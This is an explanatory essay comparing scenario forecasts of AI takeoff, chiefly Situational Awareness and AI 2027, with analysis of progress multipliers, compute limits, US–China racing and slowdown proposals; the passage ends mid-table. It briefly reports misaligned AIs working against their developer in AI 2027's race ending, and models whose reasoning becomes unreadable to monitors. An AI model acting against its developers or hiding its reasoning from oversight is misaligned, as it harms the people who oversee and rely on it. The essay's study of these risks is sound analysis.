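# Scenario forecasts of AI takeoff driven by automated researchers inside AI companies, and how they model a slowdown

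## Which scenarios are these, and what do their terms mean?

Scenario forecasts of AI takeoff describe in detail, with dates, how artificial intelligence might go from roughly human-level ability in research to far beyond it. In the most widely read ones, a leading AI company trains a model that is very good at AI research and keeps it in-house. The company sets many copies of that model to work on building the next one, which is even better at research, and progress speeds up. People outside the company keep using older or weaker systems and judge the state of the field by them.

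Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system for its own work, whether or not it also releases the system. Automated AI researchers are copies of an AI system that do the job of a human AI researcher, from choosing experiments to running them and interpreting the results. Takeoff is the period when AI progress speeds up, and it leads to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at virtually every mental task.

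### Two forecasts and a plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, 165 pages of essays released on June 4, 2024, came first. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him that April. By his account, retold in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. When he released the essays, he also launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), an early critique, defines AGI as AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* warned readers that an AI investor is not a disinterested party.

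When he announced the series, Aschenbrenner said he wrote it because virtually nobody was "pricing in what's coming in AI". He argues that if computing power and methods keep improving at their recent pace, AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", and that automated researchers could then make a decade's worth of progress on methods in a year or less. The essays also advocate guarding the AI companies' secrets and staying ahead of China.

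*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It covers several months at a time at first, then proceeds month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, after he left OpenAI in 2024. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who forecasts chip supply; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

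In an earlier forecast, a 2021 blog post, Kokotajlo correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. Alexander also lists some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo predicted a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than he had expected.

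Lifland explained why *AI 2027* was written in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thought that many people said AI might take over but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like, and that a concrete story gives critics something definite to dispute. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

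The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote it, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040; it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario's authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

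### Forecast or recommendation

Government planners usually use "scenario" to mean one of several futures against which they can test a policy. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a takeoff. It assigns them no likelihoods and states that they are not predictions. It also distinguishes between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. Under that scheme, AI 2027 attempts to describe a probable future and AI 2040 describes a preferred one.

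The AI 2027 team states its goal as "predictive accuracy". In a November 2025 note, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been the team's modal year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose someone gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because that is when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

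The note repeated a caveat given at launch, though people were always going to remember the year in the title. At the time, Astral Codex Ten told readers that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, that the others' medians ran into the early 2030s, and that they might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four-fifths of the outcomes the team expected.

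The finer details are much less likely to be right than the date. Lifland told AXRP that the particular goals the story gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The team picked the goals it thought most likely and committed to them, although any specific guess would probably be wrong. The team also could not simply write down the most likely event for each month, because the resulting story would be too calm. A shock with a 3% chance of happening in any given month will most likely not happen that month, but the chance of at least one such shock over two years is about 52%. One wrong detail therefore does little to refute the scenario. It is fairer to test the large claims, which Lifland says the team did try to get right: the timing, the speed, the AIs' misalignment (having goals other than those the developer meant to instil) and the government's involvement.

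AI 2027's forecasts are firmest through the end of 2026, where they mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research in earnest, AI 2027 says that the progress from research engineer to better than humans at everything could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

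Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work.

In a tabletop exercise, each player takes a role and pursues that role's interests. The version described on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers from the leading AI companies and congressional staff. The exercise is a decent check on whether a government or company would behave as the scenario describes, but it can't test the scenario's premise. Play starts in April 2027, when an American company already has an AI that outperforms its best coders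 and China has already stolen a copy.

The numerical forecasts published with the story also give it less independent support than they seem to. The team estimated computing power early and used those estimates directly in the text. It finished the forecasts for the timing and speed of takeoff late, when moving the events to 2028 or halving their pace would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that these later forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning, though they did help to space out the milestones.

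The team first finished the race ending, in which OpenBrain presses on with an AI that shows signs of working against it and almost everyone eventually dies. They then wrote the slowdown ending, which starts from the same point and leaves humans in control. In a boxed note, they warn that this ending is not a recommendation. They endorse slowing down over racing, but not many of the other decisions in either branch. Lifland recalls that they tried for some time to write a happier ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not make the international politics believable.

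AI 2040 gets past that difficulty partly by stipulation. As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States makes only good choices in it, while every other country has to behave as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America when that pays. (He wrote less of this one and is not a co-author.)

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defends giving policymakers a plan in story form, arguing that having to write down what happens next exposes the holes in a proposal. In the team's own example, the United States and China were to agree on a pause. While writing it, the team noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so they went back and added a crash programme to build it earlier in the story. They concede that a policy is not necessarily good because it works in a believable story, and that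 people who spell out a future in detail tend to overestimate its chances.

### Models, weights and compute

The AIs in these scenarios are developed from today's language models, which are very large artificial neural networks. A developer first trains the network to predict enormous amounts of text, then trains it to respond to instructions, and then gives it tasks and reinforces whatever scores well. Nobody programs the resulting behaviour line by line. The developer can write a document listing the goals and rules it wants the model to follow, and train the model on it, but can only infer from the model's behaviour whether it has adopted them.

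Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. In AI 2027, the weights of one of OpenBrain's models take up about three terabytes, which would fit on a single large hard drive. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it, which makes the weights a target for theft.

The file also makes it easy to add workers, because loading the same weights onto more chips creates more copies with the same skills. Aschenbrenner points out in his chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* that a company could teach one automated researcher and copy it, rather than train 100 million new hires one by one. It could also run fewer copies at a higher speed.

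Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The developer can have people or other AIs read this chain of thought for signs of trouble, but it carries little information at each step. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it has about 100,000 to choose from, each token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers that the network passes between its layers at each step. In AI 2027, OpenBrain lets its model feed those numbers back into itself directly, which could carry over 1,000 times more information, but in a form that humans can't read. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its story should turn out better.

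Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that a company uses to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Training compute is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more capability out of the same compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from these better methods. Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2, so a year of ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by about ten. This doesn't include what developers gain by turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks.

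### The progress multiplier

Automated researchers cannot quickly produce more chips, but they can improve algorithms. AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to measure how much they help. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

The supplement *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a fuller definition of the multiplier, based on two hypothetical versions of the leading company. The first uses AI freely, while the second can't use any AI from after 2024 to speed up its algorithmic research. Neither can add much compute. If the second needs N weeks to make the progress the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code thirty times faster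 than a person will raise it by far less than a factor of thirty.

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which the forecast takes to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in compute, which continues at its normal speed. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold, and a multiplier of 1.5 speeds it up about 1.25 times. The multiplier also measures only speed relative to human researchers, not how much further improvement is possible. For example, suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year and run out of improvements after five to ten years. At a multiplier of 100, AIs would halve the cost every 3.65 days and run out of improvements after 18 to 37 days.

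Any figure for the multiplier is an estimate, because no company runs a second version of itself without AI for comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuition.

The multiplier also changes how much a lead is worth. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. At a steady multiplier of 10, a three-month lead equals thirty months of algorithmic research at the ordinary pace. A company that slows down gives up that much more, and a rival that keeps going gains it. So for each scenario it matters who slows down, for how long, and which work stops. It also matters whether anyone outside the company, or in another country, could see the slowdown happening and agree to do the same.

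## How does Situational Awareness get to superintelligence, and how would it slow down?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues from trends that superintelligence will arrive by the end of the decade, whereas AI 2027 tells a month-by-month story. His views on slowing down depend on how quickly he expects AI to make the final advance to superintelligence.

### From trend lines to an automated researcher

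In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on growth in effective compute. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between the two. He expects it to grow by another 3 to 6 in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5, and reasons that a second jump of that size could take AI from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert.

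The trends alone add up to about four factors of ten in four years, a little short of that best guess. To reach five, a company would probably need a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which Aschenbrenner considered plausible but less certain than one costing tens of billions.

He also expects large gains from "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps. In 2024 a chatbot could reason usefully for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. A model that stayed on track for millions of tokens could do months of work on one problem. If it also had a computer and the documents that a new employee would read, it would become a remote worker. He thinks AI research would be one of the easier jobs for such a worker, because people already do it entirely on computers and some of the field's biggest advances were simple tweaks.

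Inferring a model's ability from effective compute is less precise than calculating the compute itself. Aschenbrenner admitted that comparing models to schoolchildren is a flawed way to measure them. He also saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall as developers ran out of internet text to train on. He guessed that they would solve this, partly because deep learning had overcome every earlier obstacle.

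### How many researchers could the chips run?

The estimate of 100 million automated researchers comes from a footnote in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner assumes tens of millions of chips, each as powerful as Nvidia's A100 and costing about $1 an hour. At the time, OpenAI charged about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, which he takes as one chip's hourly output. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, each chip does the thinking of about 5.6 people. His total of one trillion tokens an hour implies about 30 million chips.

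| | 10 million chips | 30 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per hour | 333 billion | 1 trillion |
| Human-equivalents | 56 million | 167 million |
| With half the chips kept for experiments | 28 million | 83 million |

He rounds the right-hand column up to 200 million and 100 million. The calculation treats the price of tokens as their cost. It also assumes that an automated researcher costs no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did, and that one of its tokens is worth one token of human thought. If the AI needs ten times as many tokens to reach the same conclusion, the workforce is a tenth the size. But the copies never stop, while a person works perhaps 40 of the week's 168 hours, so 83 million human-equivalents would work as many hours as about 350 million full-time staff.

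Aschenbrenner is right that the exact number matters little. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the company would still have 83,000 extra researchers, compared with the few hundred he says a leading AI company had in 2024.

Situational Awareness overstates how many fast copies of a model a company could run. It uses an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that a company can swap k³ copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times as fast. Starting from copies that think at five times human speed, it concludes that the company could run about a million at a hundred times human speed. But at five times human speed, only 20 million copies are needed to do the work of 100 million people. Making those copies 20 times faster requires a k of about 4.5 and a k³ of about 89, which leaves about 220,000 copies. Together they do the work of 22 million people, because the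 swap reduces total output in exchange for speed. Each copy would still do a year's thinking in under four days.

Aschenbrenner expects the copies to recover the lost output quickly by making models cheaper and faster to run. He notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came only a year after the original GPT-4 and ran about ten times faster, with similar scores on reasoning tests. He therefore predicts that 100 million automated researchers will be working at a hundred times human speed soon after automation begins.

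Situational Awareness infers a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress from what it calls a million times more research effort. Automated researchers would make a decade of progress, or five orders of magnitude, in one year. If speed rises as a power of effort, the exponent is one-sixth, so each tenfold increase in effort speeds up progress by less than 50%.

### The bottlenecks

Automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the people they replace. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck and accepts that it rules out an overnight takeoff. But he argues that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the same chips. They could test ideas on small models, as people already do, and by 2027 a model the size of GPT-4 could count as small. He calculates that a company could train 100,000 models of that size in a year. His colleagues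 at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. The AIs might also learn to predict results without running experiments, and any efficiency they found would free chips for more tests.

These are good reasons to expect some gain, but the figure of ten is a judgment, supported only by informal estimates from people in the field. His colleagues' estimate reaches ten only at the top of its range.

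The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading companies make most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury's explanation is that the academics lack compute. If so, adding researchers without adding chips would do little. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics had been working on other topics, don't know the companies' unpublished methods and can't think at a hundred times human speed. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI, yet hadn't pulled far ahead. These differences between academics and automated researchers are real, but they don't rule out compute as part of the explanation, and the DeepMind comparison rests on a rumour.

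Work that still needs people could hold up progress too. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the job goes at most ten times faster, and at 70% the limit is about 3.3 times. Aschenbrenner accepts this logic but argues that a company need only automate one occupation, not a whole economy. He expects the last tenth of a researcher's job to be hard to automate, and guesses that this would delay progress by a couple of years. On his slower schedule, AI makes the work 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026/27, more than three times faster in 2027/28, when it can do over 90% of the job, and ten times faster in 2028/29.

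The objection Aschenbrenner answers most fully is that ideas get harder to find. Economists would ask whether each tenfold improvement makes the next one more or less than ten times harder. He estimates that algorithms improved a hundredfold in four years while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. He assumes that a hundredfold gain in algorithms would give the company a hundred times as much automated research effort. The next hundredfold gain would need only ten times as much, so progress would sustain itself. Even if it didn't, he argues, going from hundreds of researchers to a hundred million would be a large enough one-off boost to yield several more tenfold improvements before it ran out.

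The argument leaves out the growth in compute. By his own trend, the compute used to train the leading models also grew about a hundredfold in those four years, and the researchers presumably had much more of it for experiments. Some of the progress he credits to people may therefore have come from the hardware. In a takeoff, the number of researchers grows while the supply of chips stays mostly fixed, so this reply works only if he is also right about experiments.

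Situational Awareness grants that algorithms can't improve forever. Another 25 factors of ten in efficiency would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations. It argues that five more seem achievable, because algorithms improved by about that much over the last decade and because people learn from far less data than models do. This is reasonable evidence that algorithms have room to improve, but it doesn't show how fast they could.

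Aschenbrenner expects the step from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman AI to take a year, or at most a few. *The Leopold Model*, a review of the essays, objects that if AI does reach the level of a remote worker, his timeline from there seems "strangely slow".

### Why he wants time in reserve

A takeoff at this speed leaves little time to correct mistakes. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains that developers steer their models largely by having people rate the answers and then reinforcing the good ones. This fails when people can't judge the output, such as a million lines of code in a programming language the AI invented. Within a year, a company could go from systems that people can supervise to systems that they can't, and a failure that once would have produced an embarrassing answer could cause a catastrophe. By the end, the AI would probably no longer reason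 in readable English.

Situational Awareness is still optimistic about the technical problem of alignment. It proposes making slightly superhuman systems trustworthy with a mix of methods, then putting millions of them to work on aligning their successors. The company might have to postpone its next training run, or move a large share of its chips from making AI more capable to making it safer. The examples given of a delay are three and six months.

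Aschenbrenner opposes a general halt. He had "strongly advocated against policies like an AI pause", and in *V. Parting Thoughts* he argues that America can't simply pause, because it must stay ahead of China.

Time for a slowdown has to come out of the American lead. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on China, Aschenbrenner writes that a "healthy lead", say two years, would let the United States and its allies "cash in" part of it for safety work, while a lead of only two months would leave them nothing to spare. A six-month delay would reduce a two-year lead to eighteen months, but it would turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. At a progress multiplier of 10, four months of research equals more than three years at the ordinary pace.

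Aschenbrenner thinks such a deficit could be fatal, because superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over a country with nuclear weapons. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition suffered 292 deaths.

### Treaties, and a deal from strength

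This is also why he calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". Any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that a lag of months could become permanent. It would be tempted to secretly resume work and race to superintelligence before anyone could respond, and it would fear that the other side was about to do the same.

Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, the first to cheat would have dominated the other. An agreement to stop just short of superintelligence resembles disarmament to zero if a few months' head start is decisive. How soon the other side would notice a breakout also matters, but he gives no estimate.

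Situational Awareness proposes an agreement on American terms once it is clear that the United States will win the race to superintelligence. The United States would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. The proposal is modelled on the American offer to help countries with civilian nuclear programmes if they agreed not to build bombs.

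China would have to accept this offer after losing the race, and trust a country strong enough to break its promise. Aschenbrenner argues that China would have no better option. But he also hopes the offer would discourage a last-minute attempt to sabotage the American effort, which suggests he thinks China might prefer sabotage.

### Who would order the delay?

Private companies are badly placed to use the lead to slow down, because one that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running the AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. He expects the companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers, rather than be nationalised outright. They would deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing does. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to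 a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would ideally join as partners.

Besides coordination, Aschenbrenner argues for a government project partly because only a government can protect the work from Chinese spies, and because no chief executive should command what he regards as the most powerful weapon ever built. But he presents the project mainly as a prediction, and he isn't confident that it would be competent. As an example of the decisions it would face, he describes a case where the alignment tests are ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports show that China has stolen the weights and begun its own takeoff. He doesn't say what the project should do.

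### Could anyone actually spend the lead?

A government can plan how to use its lead only if it knows roughly how large the lead is. Aschenbrenner thinks America's better algorithms could soon give it the same advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that China could make up ground by building faster. China had added about as much electricity capacity in the preceding decade as the United States has in total. American officials would have to estimate their lead from intelligence on a secret Chinese programme.

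An advantage in algorithms is also hard to convert into time. A tenfold advantage represents two years of work for human researchers, but only about ten weeks for automated researchers working ten times as fast. The advantage therefore protects the leader far better against a rival that has not yet automated its research.

*Lock Down the Labs* warns that China could close that gap at once by stealing the weights of an automated researcher and launching its own takeoff. Any American lead "would vanish". At the time, Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0, on a scale where level 4 offers some chance of defending against the most capable states. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash security programme by the companies, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority. His remedies include data centres cut off from outside networks, intensive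 vetting of staff, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because, as the research organisation RAND points out, algorithmic know-how sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Aschenbrenner says that someone could explain the essentials in a one-hour call. He still thinks the secrets can be protected, because only dozens of people need the full details of any one breakthrough and trading firms keep similar secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns that hardware from existing supply chains could contain Chinese backdoors, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

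Security measures also reduce the lead. Aschenbrenner's example is a 10% slowdown, which loses about ten weeks of progress over two years. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes a heavier burden, with researchers waiting for approvals, working without wide access to the newest models and unable to run some experiments. If these restrictions halved the pace, the company would lose a year of progress over two years. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead that grows at 90% speed is better than one that a rival steals entirely. His argument also holds for a much larger slowdown, as long as the security works.

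The leader must also want to stop. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that no AI company had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. Putting the government in charge would ease commercial pressure but add military pressure. Kannegieter's critique in Lawfare warned that if the decisive day seems close, national security officials can justify nearly anything to get there first. Officials who believed a few months could decide a war would want strong evidence before accepting a six-month delay, and Aschenbrenner expects the evidence to be ambiguous.

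A project could make the choice easier by deciding in advance what would make it stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of how the US government might run such a project, lists continually assessing how hard alignment is among its top priorities. Aschenbrenner also calls for better measurements and suggests possible red lines, such as AI reasoning that people can no longer read, but he doesn't commit the project to stopping at any of them.

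### Does the race use up the margin?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and argue that this makes a race self-defeating. If one country's AI could disarm another, the second country has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They think the second country would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or believed it could still win. Aschenbrenner expects China to understand the stakes, and a project this large would be very hard to hide. China would therefore hold back only if the race were close, leaving neither side time for safety. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants would provide that time but also give China its strongest reason to attack.

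Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Aschenbrenner about the incentives. He argues that the gain from breaking out of an agreement is so large that each side is tempted to race even if the other keeps its word. They describe a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together and each races only because it expects the other to. In that case, a reliable way for the two sides to check on each other could prevent the race.

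Other critics doubt that China was racing. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that describing the contest as inevitable helps to bring it about. Katzke and Futerman note that later in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Mateusz, who wrote a critique while working at Convergence Analysis, Katzke's own organisation, found that as of early 2025 Chinese leaders seemed mostly interested in specific applications of AI. An American crash programme could provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat, and both would then cut corners. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* likewise argues that the race narrative may be wrong about China's priorities and undermines cooperation.

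Mateusz adds that the winner of the race might not gain a decisive advantage. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. The race could end in a standoff between two heavily armed countries that took all its risks and gained nothing.

Aschenbrenner argues that China will join the race whatever America does, once it sees AI automating software engineering and AI companies worth trillions of dollars. If America held back, it would lose its lead without preventing the race, and a race with no lead is the outcome he fears most. But his evidence on Chinese chipmaking, construction and espionage concerns what China could do, and he writes that he doesn't know what its government intends.

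His security plan even depends on China not yet being fully convinced about AGI. He calls it a "saving grace" that the Chinese government probably isn't, and so isn't yet using its full capacity to spy on the AI companies. Merging those companies under the US government, with trillions of dollars from Congress, would do much to convince it.

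## How does AI 2027 get from coding agents to superintelligence inside one company?

In AI 2027 the leading company, OpenBrain, stays in private hands through the takeoff, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be running the AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. A White House staffer drafts a memo in February 2027 that includes full nationalisation among the options, but the President puts nationalisation off on the advice of his tech industry advisers. By September OpenBrain has an AI that does AI research better than any human.

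### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It plans to widen that lead by automating its own research, so it trains Agent-1 to be especially good at helping with AI research. Agent-1 knows practically every programming language and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it does badly on long tasks. The AI Futures Project compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

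Agent-2 follows in January 2027. It is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering, the design and implementation of experiments. It is weaker at research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run and draw the right lessons from them, where it outperforms only about a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists. Every researcher at the company now manages a team of AIs. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 daily with new training data, some of it from people who record themselves doing long tasks. The AI Futures Project estimates that these recordings cost about $4 billion a year, enough to pay 20,000 full-time workers $100 an hour.

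Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs by March. The first is the switch from written reasoning to internal numbers, and the second is a more efficient form of iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, the company uses a lot of compute to get better answers from a model than it would normally give, for instance by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best result. In the distillation step, the company trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly and with less compute. It then repeats both steps with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go this way. The method requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, so it worked first on maths and code. In the scenario, models can now judge less clear-cut work well enough for OpenBrain to use the method on many other tasks.

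The result is Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does any coding task the company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has human researchers, with each finishing tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house, though it releases a smaller version in July. By August its multiplier is 25, and in September it has Agent-4.

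| Date | Model | Copies | Speed compared with a human | Progress multiplier | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | – | – | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | thousands | – | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | superhuman | 10 | 5.5 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 times | about 50 | about 25 |

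The last column is the average of the multiplier and 1, because the multiplier speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress. For June this gives (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5, which the AI Futures Project rounds to about 5. In Aschenbrenner's units, algorithms and compute each add half an order of magnitude in a normal year. With a multiplier of 10, algorithms add five orders of magnitude and compute still adds half of one, so the year's total is 5.5 instead of one. Slower growth in compute doesn't cap the total, because the two gains are added together.

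### Why so much labour buys so little speed

In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. (These figures imply four copies of Agent-3 per coder, although a footnote in AI 2027 gives about eight.) The extra labour raises the multiplier only from 3 to 4, because researchers also need to run experiments to learn what works, and the supply of chips limits how many they can run.

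In June, OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running the 250,000 copies and 25% on their experiments. Most of the rest goes to training, generating data and serving customers. Doubling the number of copies would take another 6% of the compute. If that came out of the share for experiments, twice as many copies would have about a quarter less compute for experiments between them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. If coding took half of researchers' time and nothing else sped up, research would go only about twice as fast.

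Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a larger gain than that, because fast coding lets a company use its chips better. Suppose its most valuable team normally gets a fifth of the chips. Giving that team all of them would make it perhaps 1.5 times faster today, since the chips would mostly sit idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could go about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the gain from being able to shift chips this way at 1.5 to 3 times. They multiply that by 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, by another 1.2 to 2 for wasting fewer runs on bugs, and by 1.1 to 1.5 for testing more in each experiment. They then reduce the result by up to a fifth because identical copies share blind spots. The middle values give 5.8. They settle on 5, and the scenario uses 4.

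These ranges are guesses, and the method works badly for the next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the superhuman coder's standard for all the mental work of AI research. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the same list to this milestone, they got a multiplier of 417. They thought this was too high, so they used surveys instead, which gave about 25.

Extra labour explains little of the multiplier's rise between March and September. The copies do as much thinking as 6 million people in March and 15 million in September, a 2.5-fold increase, while the multiplier grows more than twelvefold. Most of the rise has to come from better research, especially better research taste. In June OpenBrain's best people still have better taste than the AIs, and research would slow by 50% without them. By September a single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is already better than any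 of them.

Lifland told the AXRP podcast that limited compute caps the gains from better coding much sooner than the gains from better research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments. In the team's later model, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research by only about 15 times if taste stays fixed. Better taste works like extra compute, because a researcher who picks experiments twice as well gets twice as much out of the same chips.

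There is some evidence that taste matters this much. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with 3.25 times coming from taste alone. The survey is tiny and covers only differences between humans. The scenario also needs AI to go far beyond the best human, and the forecast bases this on an argument that humans are unlikely to be near the upper limit.

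A calculation in AI 2027's footnotes gives a rough idea of how much OpenBrain's methods improve by the time of Agent-4. If a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 30-year-old has used about 10²⁴ in total. Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as many to learn the same skills, or 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is also the amount AI 2027 assigns to training Agent-1. In under two years, then, OpenBrain's researchers, most of them AIs, learn to get human-level skill from the same amount of compute that produced Agent-1, a scatterbrained assistant.

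Compute also keeps OpenBrain ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By August, DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2 and keeps receiving OpenBrain's secrets, but it progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace. China has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20%.

### Turning human years into months

The takeoff supplement covers the time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long OpenBrain's human researchers would need without AI help or extra chips. They then divide that estimate by the progress multiplier, which rises during the step.

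| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Median date in the forecast | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 |
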